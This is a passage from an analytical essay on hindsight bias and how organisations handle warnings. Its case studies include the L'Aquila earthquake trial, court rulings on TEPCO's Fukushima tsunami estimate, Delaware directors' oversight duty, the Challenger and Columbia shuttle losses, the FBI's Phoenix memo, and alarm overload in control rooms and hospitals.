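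Guilbault and colleagues found that attempts to reduce the bias had not produced smaller effects in the studies they reviewed. In a review of the field since 1975, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff likewise concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but says that helping them reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Dekker asks investigators to do roughly this, so Dekker's method is at least the right kind of remedy, although Fischhoff's tentative suggestion is weak support for it.

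Keeping the outcome from the people judging the decision would be more reliable. Legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors decide about negligence without knowing what happened, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that anyone could hide an accident from a jury. A milder version would have the jury decide who was at fault before it hears about the injuries. In mock trials that Peters describes, defendants won more often under this arrangement, but the plaintiffs who won got more money.

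Peters did not want lawmakers to change the law based on such experiments. Jurors in real trials hear far more facts, have more at stake and argue with each other before they decide. Some distrust people who sue, which may offset part of the hindsight bias. An experimenter can compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, but everyone in a real court knows it. Real cases can still show what judges disagree about when they all know the outcome.

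### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when six scientists and a government official met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the risk. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed about 300 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for manslaughter and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros in damages.

In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) treat the verdict as an example of hindsight bias. They write that the group had made an educated guess about the future, and that the court "likely made an overeducated guess" about what the group should have known. Many scientists took the same view at the time and protested that nobody can predict an earthquake.

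In his written reasons, the trial judge, Marco Billi, faulted the group for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, not for failing to predict an earthquake. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the official from the civil protection department, had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. Seismologists did not accept this idea in 2009 either, so it could be judged bad advice without knowing that an earthquake would follow. Relatives told the court that some victims would normally have slept outdoors after a strong tremor but had stayed inside because of such reassurances.

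In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. Like Billi, the appeal judges knew how that night had ended, but they looked separately at what each person had said and done beforehand. Their decision does not prove that Billi was biased. A judge may sincerely try to consider only what people knew at the time, but Fischhoff's students tried to do the same, and knowing the outcome still affected their judgement.

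### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2002 a Japanese government body for earthquake research published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, which runs along the country's Pacific coast. It estimated a 20 per cent chance, over thirty years, of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 that would cause a large tsunami somewhere along the trench, and it did not exclude the stretch off Fukushima. In March 2008 engineers at a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used this assessment to calculate that the water could rise to 15.7 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

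TEPCO staff took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June 2008. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and the company built no new defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

The estimate was close to the roughly 15 metres that the water reached in places, but this was partly luck. The engineers had assumed a much smaller earthquake, and their highest figure was for the southern end of the site. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and sent water over the whole seaward side. Someone who knows only the estimated and actual heights will think the engineers foresaw more than they did.

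Japanese courts have dealt with the estimate several times:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Held that the state did not owe damages to evacuees |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen (about $95 billion) in a suit by shareholders |
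| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Reversed the shareholders' award |

After the last decision, the shareholders said they would take the case to the Supreme Court.

A criminal court needs stronger proof than a civil one, so the acquittals of 2019 and the award of 2022 could both have been right. The difference in standard of proof does not explain why two civil courts reached opposite results in 2022 and 2025. Knowing the outcome does not explain it either, because all of the judges knew about the meltdowns. They disagreed about how far the executives should have trusted the assessment and what it would have required them to do.

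In the criminal trial, the judges in effect asked whether the executives had been obliged to shut the plant down. They thought such a drastic step needed firmer grounds than the assessment offered. The research body had rated its own confidence in the probability as low, and other official bodies had not adopted its conclusions. These doubts were on record well before 2011, so a defender of the executives can cite them without relying on hindsight.

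In July 2022 the district court judges considered a cheaper precaution, making the main buildings and important equipment rooms watertight, and thought TEPCO could have done this in time. They found the assessment reliable enough that the company could not disregard it. They accepted that Muto could reasonably ask the engineering society for advice, but saw fault in doing nothing to protect the plant while the society worked. In 2025 the high court judges returned to the question of a shutdown and decided that the executives had not had strong enough grounds to order one.

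Under Hand's test, both courts could have been using the same probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown may well justify fitting watertight doors, but perhaps not shutting down a plant that supplies a large part of the country. The judges of July 2022 were right to ask about cheap measures, which a warning can justify even when it is too doubtful to justify drastic ones. What a neighbouring company did at the time is also better evidence of what was reasonable than anything an expert says after a meltdown, and it supports the judges' case. Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai plant further down the coast, had begun earthworks and waterproofing in response to the same assessment before 2011.

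The doors might not have held. In the case about the state's liability, three of the four Supreme Court justices thought that defences designed for the estimated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, and the fourth dissented. If the majority was right, TEPCO's executives could have been wrong to wait without their delay causing the accident.

### What Delaware asks of directors

Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, mostly don't have to deal with this kind of argument. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, even if they turned out badly. Strohmaier and colleagues connect the rule with the fear that a reasoned decision may look like a wild hunch years later. Doctors have no such protection. Peters reports that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law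 professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar standard for them but preferred splitting trials.

Directors have a duty of oversight, which goes back to a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million because of illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for getting important information to them. Shareholders can win a case over this duty if the board made no real attempt to set up a system, or if it had one and consciously failed to use it, for instance by ignoring "red flags", signs of wrongdoing that reached the directors. An honest misjudgement is not enough. Allen called breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

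After the financial crisis of 2008, Citigroup shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored red flags about risky mortgages, such as falling house prices and the failure of mortgage lenders. In 2009 the court dismissed this claim. The red flags suggested that an investment might lose money, not that employees were breaking the law, and the judge did not want to decide in hindsight how much risk a bank should have taken. Wohlstetter urged similar caution about the signals before Pearl Harbor. News of falling house prices was public in 2007, but many people who read it expected the market to recover.

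In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholders' case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead after bacteria in the company's products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the minutes of board meetings gave no sign that the directors had heard about them. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule about which reports managers had to bring to it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and that the directors could not defend themselves by saying nobody had told them.

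This is close to the third view, which judges the way an organisation sorts its warnings. The shareholders only had to allege that laboratory reports had no way to reach the board, without showing that a particular report should have alarmed it. A critic could have made the same allegation before anyone fell ill. If a board has a system that works reasonably well and one memo still gets lost, the directors are probably safe from liability.

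The duty sets a low standard, however. A board can satisfy it with a committee that meets every quarter and learns very little. The rule also does not fully remove hindsight, because shareholders usually sue only after something has gone wrong.

### What an experiment on real files could settle

Most of the experiments used passages that take a few minutes to read, or half an hour at most. An inquiry may have months, a staff and a million documents. The extra documents could correct the bias. If emails show that a manager asked three good questions about a memo and got reassuring answers, it is harder to call the manager careless. But they also give investigators more to choose from, and Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered with only twelve to look at.

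The experimenters also gave participants the facts. Everyone in the Duluth experiment read the same memo, whereas an investigator first has to find the memo and decide that it matters. The experiments would understate the bias in inquiries if knowing the outcome distorts the search more than the reading, but overstate it if careful work on the files corrects the bias.

Researchers could test for hindsight bias using a year of safety reports from an airline or a chemical company, including one about a danger that later caused an accident and several hundred about dangers that did not. Teams of professional investigators would have several weeks to review all the reports. Half of the teams would know about the accident, and the others would believe they were doing a routine audit. Each team would list the warnings it thought should have reached the executives.

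If Dekker and Perrow are right, the informed teams would nearly always list the fatal report, and the uninformed teams rarely would. If the usual conclusion of inquiries is right, both groups would list it. The uninformed teams' lists would also show how many other reports looked just as serious, which matters for judging the company's filter.

The researchers could borrow another idea from Fischhoff and tell a few teams about an accident that never happened, such as a fire in a part of the plant that has never had one. Those teams would search the same archive for warnings that management had ignored. If their files were as convincing as the one about the real accident, nobody should trust such a file on its own.

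## Whether the decisive warnings could be told apart at the time: Challenger, Columbia and the Phoenix memo

No one appears to have run that experiment, so the best evidence comes from archives. Much of the paperwork on three American disasters is public: the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Before each disaster, someone who knew the subject gave a warning that now looks prophetic, but people who have read the files disagree about how it looked at the time.

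We can limit the influence of knowing the outcome by asking five questions that anyone could have answered from papers written beforehand. Was the warning specific? Did the sender have relevant expertise? Did the warning contradict an assumption that safety depended on? Was there an easy way to check it? Did anyone reply to it?

### The rings in Challenger's boosters

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber loops called O-rings kept the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them, expected no hot gas to touch the rings. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. But tests from 1977 onwards showed that the joint opened slightly as the pressure rose, which could leave the secondary ring loose. In December 1982 NASA formally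 stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup, though managers went on talking as if the joint had two working seals.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced what the engineers found after that and what managers did about it.

| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
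| February 1984 | Two joints had damaged rings | Accepted some erosion, because Thiokol calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inch |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far (53°F, or 12°C), soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a secondary one | Cut an 18-page analysis that mentioned cold to one page that did not |
| June 1985 | In the joint at a booster's nozzle, a primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |
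| January 1986 | Work on a better seal was unfinished | Listed the problem as closed, five days before Challenger flew |

In 1984 Thiokol relied on a laboratory test in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.095 inch cut out of it. That was 0.005 inch more than the worst predicted damage, although later tests raised the survivable cut to 0.125 inch.

A launch constraint should keep the shuttle on the ground until somebody has solved the problem or shown that it won't recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that he took it to mean reviewing the evidence again before each flight. He called the January closure a clerical error. Thiokol had asked Marshall to close the matter. When Rogers asked a Thiokol engineer why, the engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

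### Boisjoly's memo and the night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the joints, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. He said the company had been wrong to fly without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. If a joint between segments behaved like the nozzle joint in the table, he wrote, whether it held would be "a jump ball", and the result could be "loss of human life". He wanted a full-time team on the problem at once.

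In an account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalled that an attempt to form a team in July had virtually failed, and that his memo "finally got some response". The team first met on 15 August. Almost nobody outside the company knew of the memo, because Boisjoly's boss had stamped it "company private". Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, proposed thicker rings and shims (thin metal strips that tighten the joint) as a stopgap, in a memo that the Online Ethics Center also reproduces. Thompson later told the commission that some people had worried that staff would confuse two rings of nearly the same size. By October the team's members were complaining that other departments were holding them up, and one began his report with "HELP!"

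The memo was about a joint that was weak in any weather, and the warning about cold came six months later. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. In a telephone conference with Marshall and the launch site that evening, they advised against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, because that flight's boosters had come back with thick black soot between the rings.

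According to testimony published by the Rogers Commission, somebody asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, and he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the new limit might delay the launch until April.

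Thiokol's people left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. When Thiokol rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and no one spoke.

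That manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the officials above him, although his deputy had suggested preparing them. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, because bad weather was keeping the ships that collected used boosters from their station, but they did not mention the rings. Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F, just below freezing. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

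The commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and that those who made it would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also criticised Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the commission as finding that managers who knew or should have known about the hazard had failed to prevent "a predictable accident".

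Some of the evidence for what top officials would have done is weak. The launch director and the head of Marshall both testified that the full story would have changed their minds, but they said so a month after the accident had killed seven people. Thiokol and Marshall had also briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the rings in August 1985 and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters had let the flights continue. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the launch. If Thiokol had held to its advice, Challenger would almost certainly not have launched that morning.

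### Vaughan's mixed, weak and routine signals

Diane Vaughan wanted to study an organisation that broke its own rules, and NASA looked like a good example. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind in the National Archives when she realised that the commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used. "Acceptable risk", which sounds reckless to an outsider, was NASA's name for a formal judgement that engineers had to make before every flight.

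Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes three ways in which signs of danger came to seem less serious. A mixed signal is a sign of danger followed by signs that all is well. For example, a flight returned with a damaged O-ring, engineers found a cause, such as a piece of lint, and several later flights returned without damage. A weak signal is hard to interpret or seems unlikely to recur, like the damage of January 1985, which followed three freezing nights that people took for freak weather. A routine signal occurs so often that people see it as proof that they understand the machine. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the engineers thought they knew why.

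Vaughan calls the result the normalisation of deviance. A group finds a departure from the design, analyses it and accepts it, then judges the next departure against that one. Nobody needs to lie or break a rule, and each decision looks sensible by itself. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she explains why people higher up did not intervene. They knew about the O-rings but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was.

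Vaughan's account of the night before the launch is more favourable to the managers than the commission's. The engineers who opposed the launch had recommended flying on earlier occasions, and some of their charts came from presentations that had supported those launches. They asked for a minimum temperature of 53°F but included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. Some favoured launching, but the commission called only opponents to testify. People at the other two sites did not know that engineers in Utah still objected, and the most senior person on the call at Marshall was already listing whom to phone to cancel the launch.

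I find this convincing about the years before 1986, with one reservation. The ring that lost 0.171 inch had lost nearly twice what Thiokol's model allowed. Mulloy's explanation was that the ring had never sealed and that a low-pressure leak test had failed to show this, but a result that far outside the model is still hard to call routine.

Her case for the last night is weaker, because by then the concern about cold was more than a hunch. In bench tests that Thiokol reported to Marshall in August 1985, engineers squeezed a piece of ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster the rings had a fraction of a second to seal. A sceptic could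 have replied that shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so the test must exaggerate the danger.

Vaughan also reports that engineers had never before recommended against a launch on its eve. Her account implies that this warning, unlike the alerts before Pearl Harbor, did not follow a series of similar false alarms. The engineers had also supported many earlier launches, which should have made their objection more informative.

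Vaughan and the commission differ on whether anyone broke the rules. She found that managers followed every rule for deciding on a launch. The commission cited NASA's problem-reporting system, which required launch constraints to be reported to the programme's managers. The constraint on the rings was not reported to them. Both could be right, since these were different sets of rules.

### What the other flights showed about cold

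On the night, people compared the temperatures of the flights on which rings had suffered damage. There were seven such flights if we count only the joints between segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they show no clear pattern. But the flights without damage belong in the comparison too. The Rogers Commission counted them:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged or overheated rings |
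|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The University of Waterloo uses the case to show students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data. The managers and engineers had looked only at the bad cases, as inquiries also tend to do.

The pattern of damage on cold flights would have been suggestive but not conclusive evidence that temperature mattered. If temperature made no difference, and the seven cases of damage had fallen at random among 24 flights, the chance of all four coldest flights being among them would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the leak test had also changed. From February 1984 Marshall had all these joints tested at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after that. Six of the fifteen flights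 in this period had damage, which raises the chance of the same pattern to about 1 in 90. If we leave out the cold flight that took off sixteen days before Challenger, because the people on the call may not yet have known about its rings, the chance is 1 in 36.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley properly analysed how temperature affected damage to the O-rings. They used logistic regression to fit a smooth curve to the chance of damage at each temperature, using data on both damaged and undamaged rings. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. Combining the curve with an estimate of how damage leads to disaster, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

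They knew how the launch had ended and knew to look at temperature. But Thiokol's engineers had named that variable before the launch, and everybody on the call was arguing about it, so it can't be dismissed as one chosen to fit the outcome. Plotting two dozen points would have taken less time than Thiokol's private discussion did.

The more serious problem is that no shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F depends on the curve continuing 22 degrees beyond the data. But a prudent manager wouldn't have needed the estimate. It was enough to know that damage had become more common in the cold and that the forecast was far outside anyone's experience. The precaution was also fairly modest. Thiokol had first suggested a delay until around noon or the afternoon, when, as Vaughan notes, forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

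Even on these figures, Challenger would probably have survived. At a 13 per cent risk, about seven launches in eight would have succeeded, and people would have taken a success as further reassurance. The decision to launch was bad because that risk was too high for a crew of seven. Even the 2 per cent risk estimated for 60°F is high, since over 24 flights it gives a 38 per cent chance of losing at least one shuttle. This supports what Boisjoly had written in July, when he was worried about the joint rather than the weather.

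After the accident, NASA devised a method for ranking the thousands of parts whose failure could be fatal. A National Academies committee that reviewed the method worked through the O-ring history as an example of trend analysis. Any engineer at Marshall or Thiokol could have done a similar analysis in 1985, but nobody was assigned to do it.

### Foam on Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

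Foam had come off the tank since the early flights, perhaps on every flight. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that this ramp had shed foam on a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam strikes. After each one, technicians replaced some heat-resistant tiles, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem.

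In October 2002, two flights before Columbia, a big piece of the same ramp dented a metal ring on one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier strikes from the ramp had received. They set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

Many other risks competed for attention. NASA then listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, allowing the shuttle to fly without a redesign. Reviewing one waiver every working day would have taken about thirteen years. NASA had left more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for a decade.

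All of Vaughan's types of signal appear here as well. She worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the board adopted her term for its account of both accidents. It described NASA's engineering experience as "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. Engineers, including Boisjoly, had written increasingly worried memos about the rings, but the board found no similar series of memos about foam. The board also rejected a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, who had compared flying with damaged rings to Russian roulette. It argued that a person playing that game knows death may be close, and that NASA's people didn't know this.

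*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recounts that in 1988 NASA invited an outside researcher to analyse risks in the shuttle, and she chose to study the tiles. But the fatal damage to Columbia was to a carbon panel on the wing's front edge, and NASA had never tested what foam from the ramp would do to one. Before launch, the information about foam formed a pattern that somebody should have plotted, but it is hard to name a date when a particular person should have raised the alarm.

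The day after launch, however, engineers saw the strike on film and recognised it as the largest they knew of. They formed a team to assess the damage and wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. Three requests went forward by different routes in the first week. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that programme managers cancelled a request from Kennedy Space Center that had already reached the Defense Department, and that NASA apologised to the military for not using "proper channels".

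Managers asked the damage team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how. The team could not prove that the wing was in danger without seeing it. It fell back on a computer model called Crater, using it for an impact 400 times outside the range that engineers had validated. The team left a slide about the need for pictures out of its presentation. An official then condensed the presentation into a short spoken briefing for the mission's managers that omitted most of the uncertainty. Linda Ham, who chaired the managers' meetings, had already said several times that foam was not a danger to the flight. When she asked if anyone had anything to add, the team's engineers kept quiet. One of them, Rodney Rocha, had drafted an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers.

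Thiokol's engineers had been in the same position. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but in both cases they had to show that it was unsafe. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he hadn't noticed this reversal until days later.

The pictures might not have saved anyone. The board thought NASA could perhaps have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew, but only by hurrying and accepting a lot of risk. That uncertainty should not affect our judgement of the refusal, because the engineers had asked for the wing to be checked without claiming that it was broken.

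### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and to colleagues in New York. He had noticed that a surprising number of the people he was investigating were studying at local aviation schools. He thought Osama bin Laden might be sending students to such schools across the United States.

Williams asked headquarters to list the country's aviation schools and contact them, to discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies, and to seek authority to obtain visa details of people applying to the schools. He gave the memo routine priority. Analysts in two headquarters units discussed it, passed it to one other field office, and closed the request in early August, noting that they would return to it. The managers of both units were among the addressees, but neither saw the memo before 11 September.

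This looks shocking in hindsight, but a congressional inquiry later reported that the FBI's computer system held 68,000 unassigned counter-terrorism leads going back to 1995. A clerk might have compiled a list of schools in a few weeks, but checking the students would have been a much bigger job. The bureau's director, Robert Mueller, told the Senate in 2002 that the country had more than 2,000 such schools with about 20,000 students.

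Williams had not predicted the attacks. He told investigators that he had been thinking more of a bomb on an aircraft than of suicide pilots, and none of the people he named was a hijacker. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on his memo would have uncovered the plot. It thought the memo might have led the FBI to take more seriously the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents detained in Minnesota that August. The Commission's view seems about right. The memo would have been worth keeping in view and comparing with the next odd report about a flight school, but it did not justify grounding aircraft.

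### Five questions about four warnings

Challenger had two warnings that differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Boisjoly's memo, July 1985 | Thiokol's first advice, January 1986 | Requests for pictures of Columbia, January 2003 | Phoenix memo, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific?** | Yes: a particular joint and the loss of a crew | Yes: no launch below 53°F | Fairly: a known strike, unknown damage | Partly: a kind of school, but no plot or target |
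| **Relevant expertise?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Contradicted a safety assumption?** | Yes: that the secondary ring was a backup | Yes: that the seal would work in the cold | Yes: that foam could not endanger a flight | Not clearly |
| **Cheap check?** | Partly: thicker shims soon, a new design in years | Yes: plot every flight, or wait some hours | Yes: take photographs | Partly: a list of schools, but not thousands of students |
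| **Answer?** | A team, with too little support | Managers disputed it, and Thiokol withdrew it | Managers refused | Analysts closed it, and their managers never saw it |

The row on expertise does not separate these warnings, and it would probably help little in most organisations full of experts. The questions about assumptions and easy checks are more useful. A mistake matters more if the warning concerns something everybody relies on. An easy check, like the cheap precautions at Fukushima, can be worth making even if the people in charge doubt the warning. For example, Ham could have asked for photographs even if she thought the foam was harmless.

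On this test, Thiokol's advice and the requests for pictures stood out at the time, while the Phoenix memo barely stood out, if at all. Boisjoly's memo falls in between. It was as clear as Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island and more alarming, but it reached a vice-president who agreed with it and acted. The company failed afterwards, when it let the team struggle.

Columbia involved both a pattern missed over years and a request refused within days. Each decision about foam was small and had a reason behind it, and the people who made it had just watched a shuttle land safely. We can fault NASA for having no one to track the trend, but it is hard to fault whoever signed the papers for a particular flight. The refusal of the pictures, however, was a specific decision with a known date. Named people asked for them, and the managers had about two weeks to provide them but refused without answering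 the engineers' question. Vaughan's theory explains that after years of harmless foam the managers saw no reason to look, but it does not show that refusing was reasonable.

Thiokol's managers had only hours to decide, which excuses them a little. But if they had been too cautious, the launch would merely have been delayed.

### Records that would settle more of it

All four warnings are in the table because disasters followed them, so someone would still have to ask the same five questions about warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

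Vaughan has already made part of this comparison for the telephone conference by establishing that it had no precedent. Boisjoly's memo needs to be compared with other letters to Thiokol's vice-presidents in 1984 and 1985. Lund's limited response looks like rationing if a dozen of those letters predicted deaths from a dozen different parts, but much worse if only Boisjoly's did. Marshall's problem-tracking system could show how many other launch constraints managers had waived six times in a row, and how many of those problems later proved harmless.

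For Columbia, the useful records would cover earlier requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, the reasons for granting or refusing them, and the anomalies that engineers closed because they resembled past ones. These records may be hard to assemble. The accident investigation board was surprised at how long NASA took to produce basic data on trends.

The FBI's files matter most because the Phoenix memo is the hardest of the four to judge. A researcher with access could draw 500 of the 68,000 leads at random, remove the names and dates, and ask experienced agents which ones they would have sent to a manager. If even 1 per cent of the leads were as specific as Williams's memo, the bureau had about 680 like it, and the analysts who closed it acted as others in their place would have. But if the memo was one of only five or six that specific among all the leads, the analysts' managers should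 have read it in July.

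## Whether sending more warnings upward helps: alarm overload and methods of sorting

An organisation that has missed a warning like the Phoenix memo usually responds by telling its staff to pass more warnings up. The example of a company with 1,000 warnings a year suggested that this can backfire once readers run out of time, but its numbers were hypothetical. Control rooms and hospitals have real data, because their machines log each alarm and often how long somebody took to answer it.

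### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. The control system showed a valve in that unit as open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out. About five hours later some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

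The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. Its *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes "a barrage of alarms" that lasted the whole five hours. In the last eleven minutes two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The operators missed alarms that pointed to the real problem because there were so many others. The refinery had classed 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the label hardly helped the operators choose which to deal with first.

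Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. The control screens gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the waste-gas pipework without properly assessing the consequences, and people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An operator with only ten alarms to read could still have believed the false reading from the valve.

An explosion at the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people in 1998. Operators there usually received three or four hundred alarms a day, according to an account quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Investigators once counted 8,500 in a twelve-hour shift, about twelve a minute. Operators can work under such conditions only by ignoring most of the alarms.

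The best-known guide on the subject in the process industries is *Alarm Systems* (2024), first published in 1999 by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to Human Factors 101, it limits alarms to an average of one every ten minutes in steady running, and to fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. A normal day at Longford had more than twice as many alarms as the first limit allows. The two operators at Milford Haven were getting alarms at about 25 times the second limit.

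Emerson, a company that sells control systems, explains that the targets in this guide and two similar standards rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. That experience has some value, but the figures shouldn't be treated as a measured limit on human attention. HSE's own principles are less exact and probably easier to apply elsewhere. Under them, every alarm should have a defined response and arrive early enough for the operator to carry it out.

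### Alarms that come too fast and alarms that are usually wrong

Too many alarms could leave people too little time to look at each one, or could lead them to stop looking because most turn out to be nothing. The second problem could arise even on a board, whose members have days to read their papers but may come to expect that nothing in them is urgent.

Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried to separate the effect of the alarm rate from that of the share of alarms that were targets. They asked 45 people to pick out target alarms from a scrolling list while also comparing pairs of rotated shapes. Some people saw one alarm a second, others one every four or eight seconds. The targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total. People did worse at one alarm a second than at either slower rate, and no better at one every eight seconds than at one every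 four. The share of targets made no detectable difference.

The experiment had only five people in each of its nine groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But Stanton and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which engineers suppressed 80 per cent of the alarms on a simulated plant. The operators took longer to bring the plant under control and made more adjustments. One explanation is that alarms that need no action still help an operator follow what the plant is doing. A safety department that passes on only the few worst reports may deprive executives of similar context.

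Other experiments have found that people do respond less often to unreliable alarms. In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of varying reliability. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if half the alarms were true, they answered about half. This is close to the simplest assumption Roulston and Smith made about the villagers in Aesop's fable.

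The two results are compatible. Stanton's participants had to classify every alarm, so the experiment measured whether they could find the serious ones. Participants in the other experiment could decide whether an alarm was worth the interruption. A board's situation is closer to the second, since directors don't have to classify each line of a risk register. But extending the pattern very far would be rash. In the earlier example, only 3.5 per cent of the warnings that reached executives were serious, and people who matched their attention to that figure would read almost nothing.

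### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have the most data on alarm overload. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent messages on a screen, but nurses still heard 187 alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

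Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm, and found that 88.8 per cent were false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 genuine episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent ended too soon to warrant treatment.

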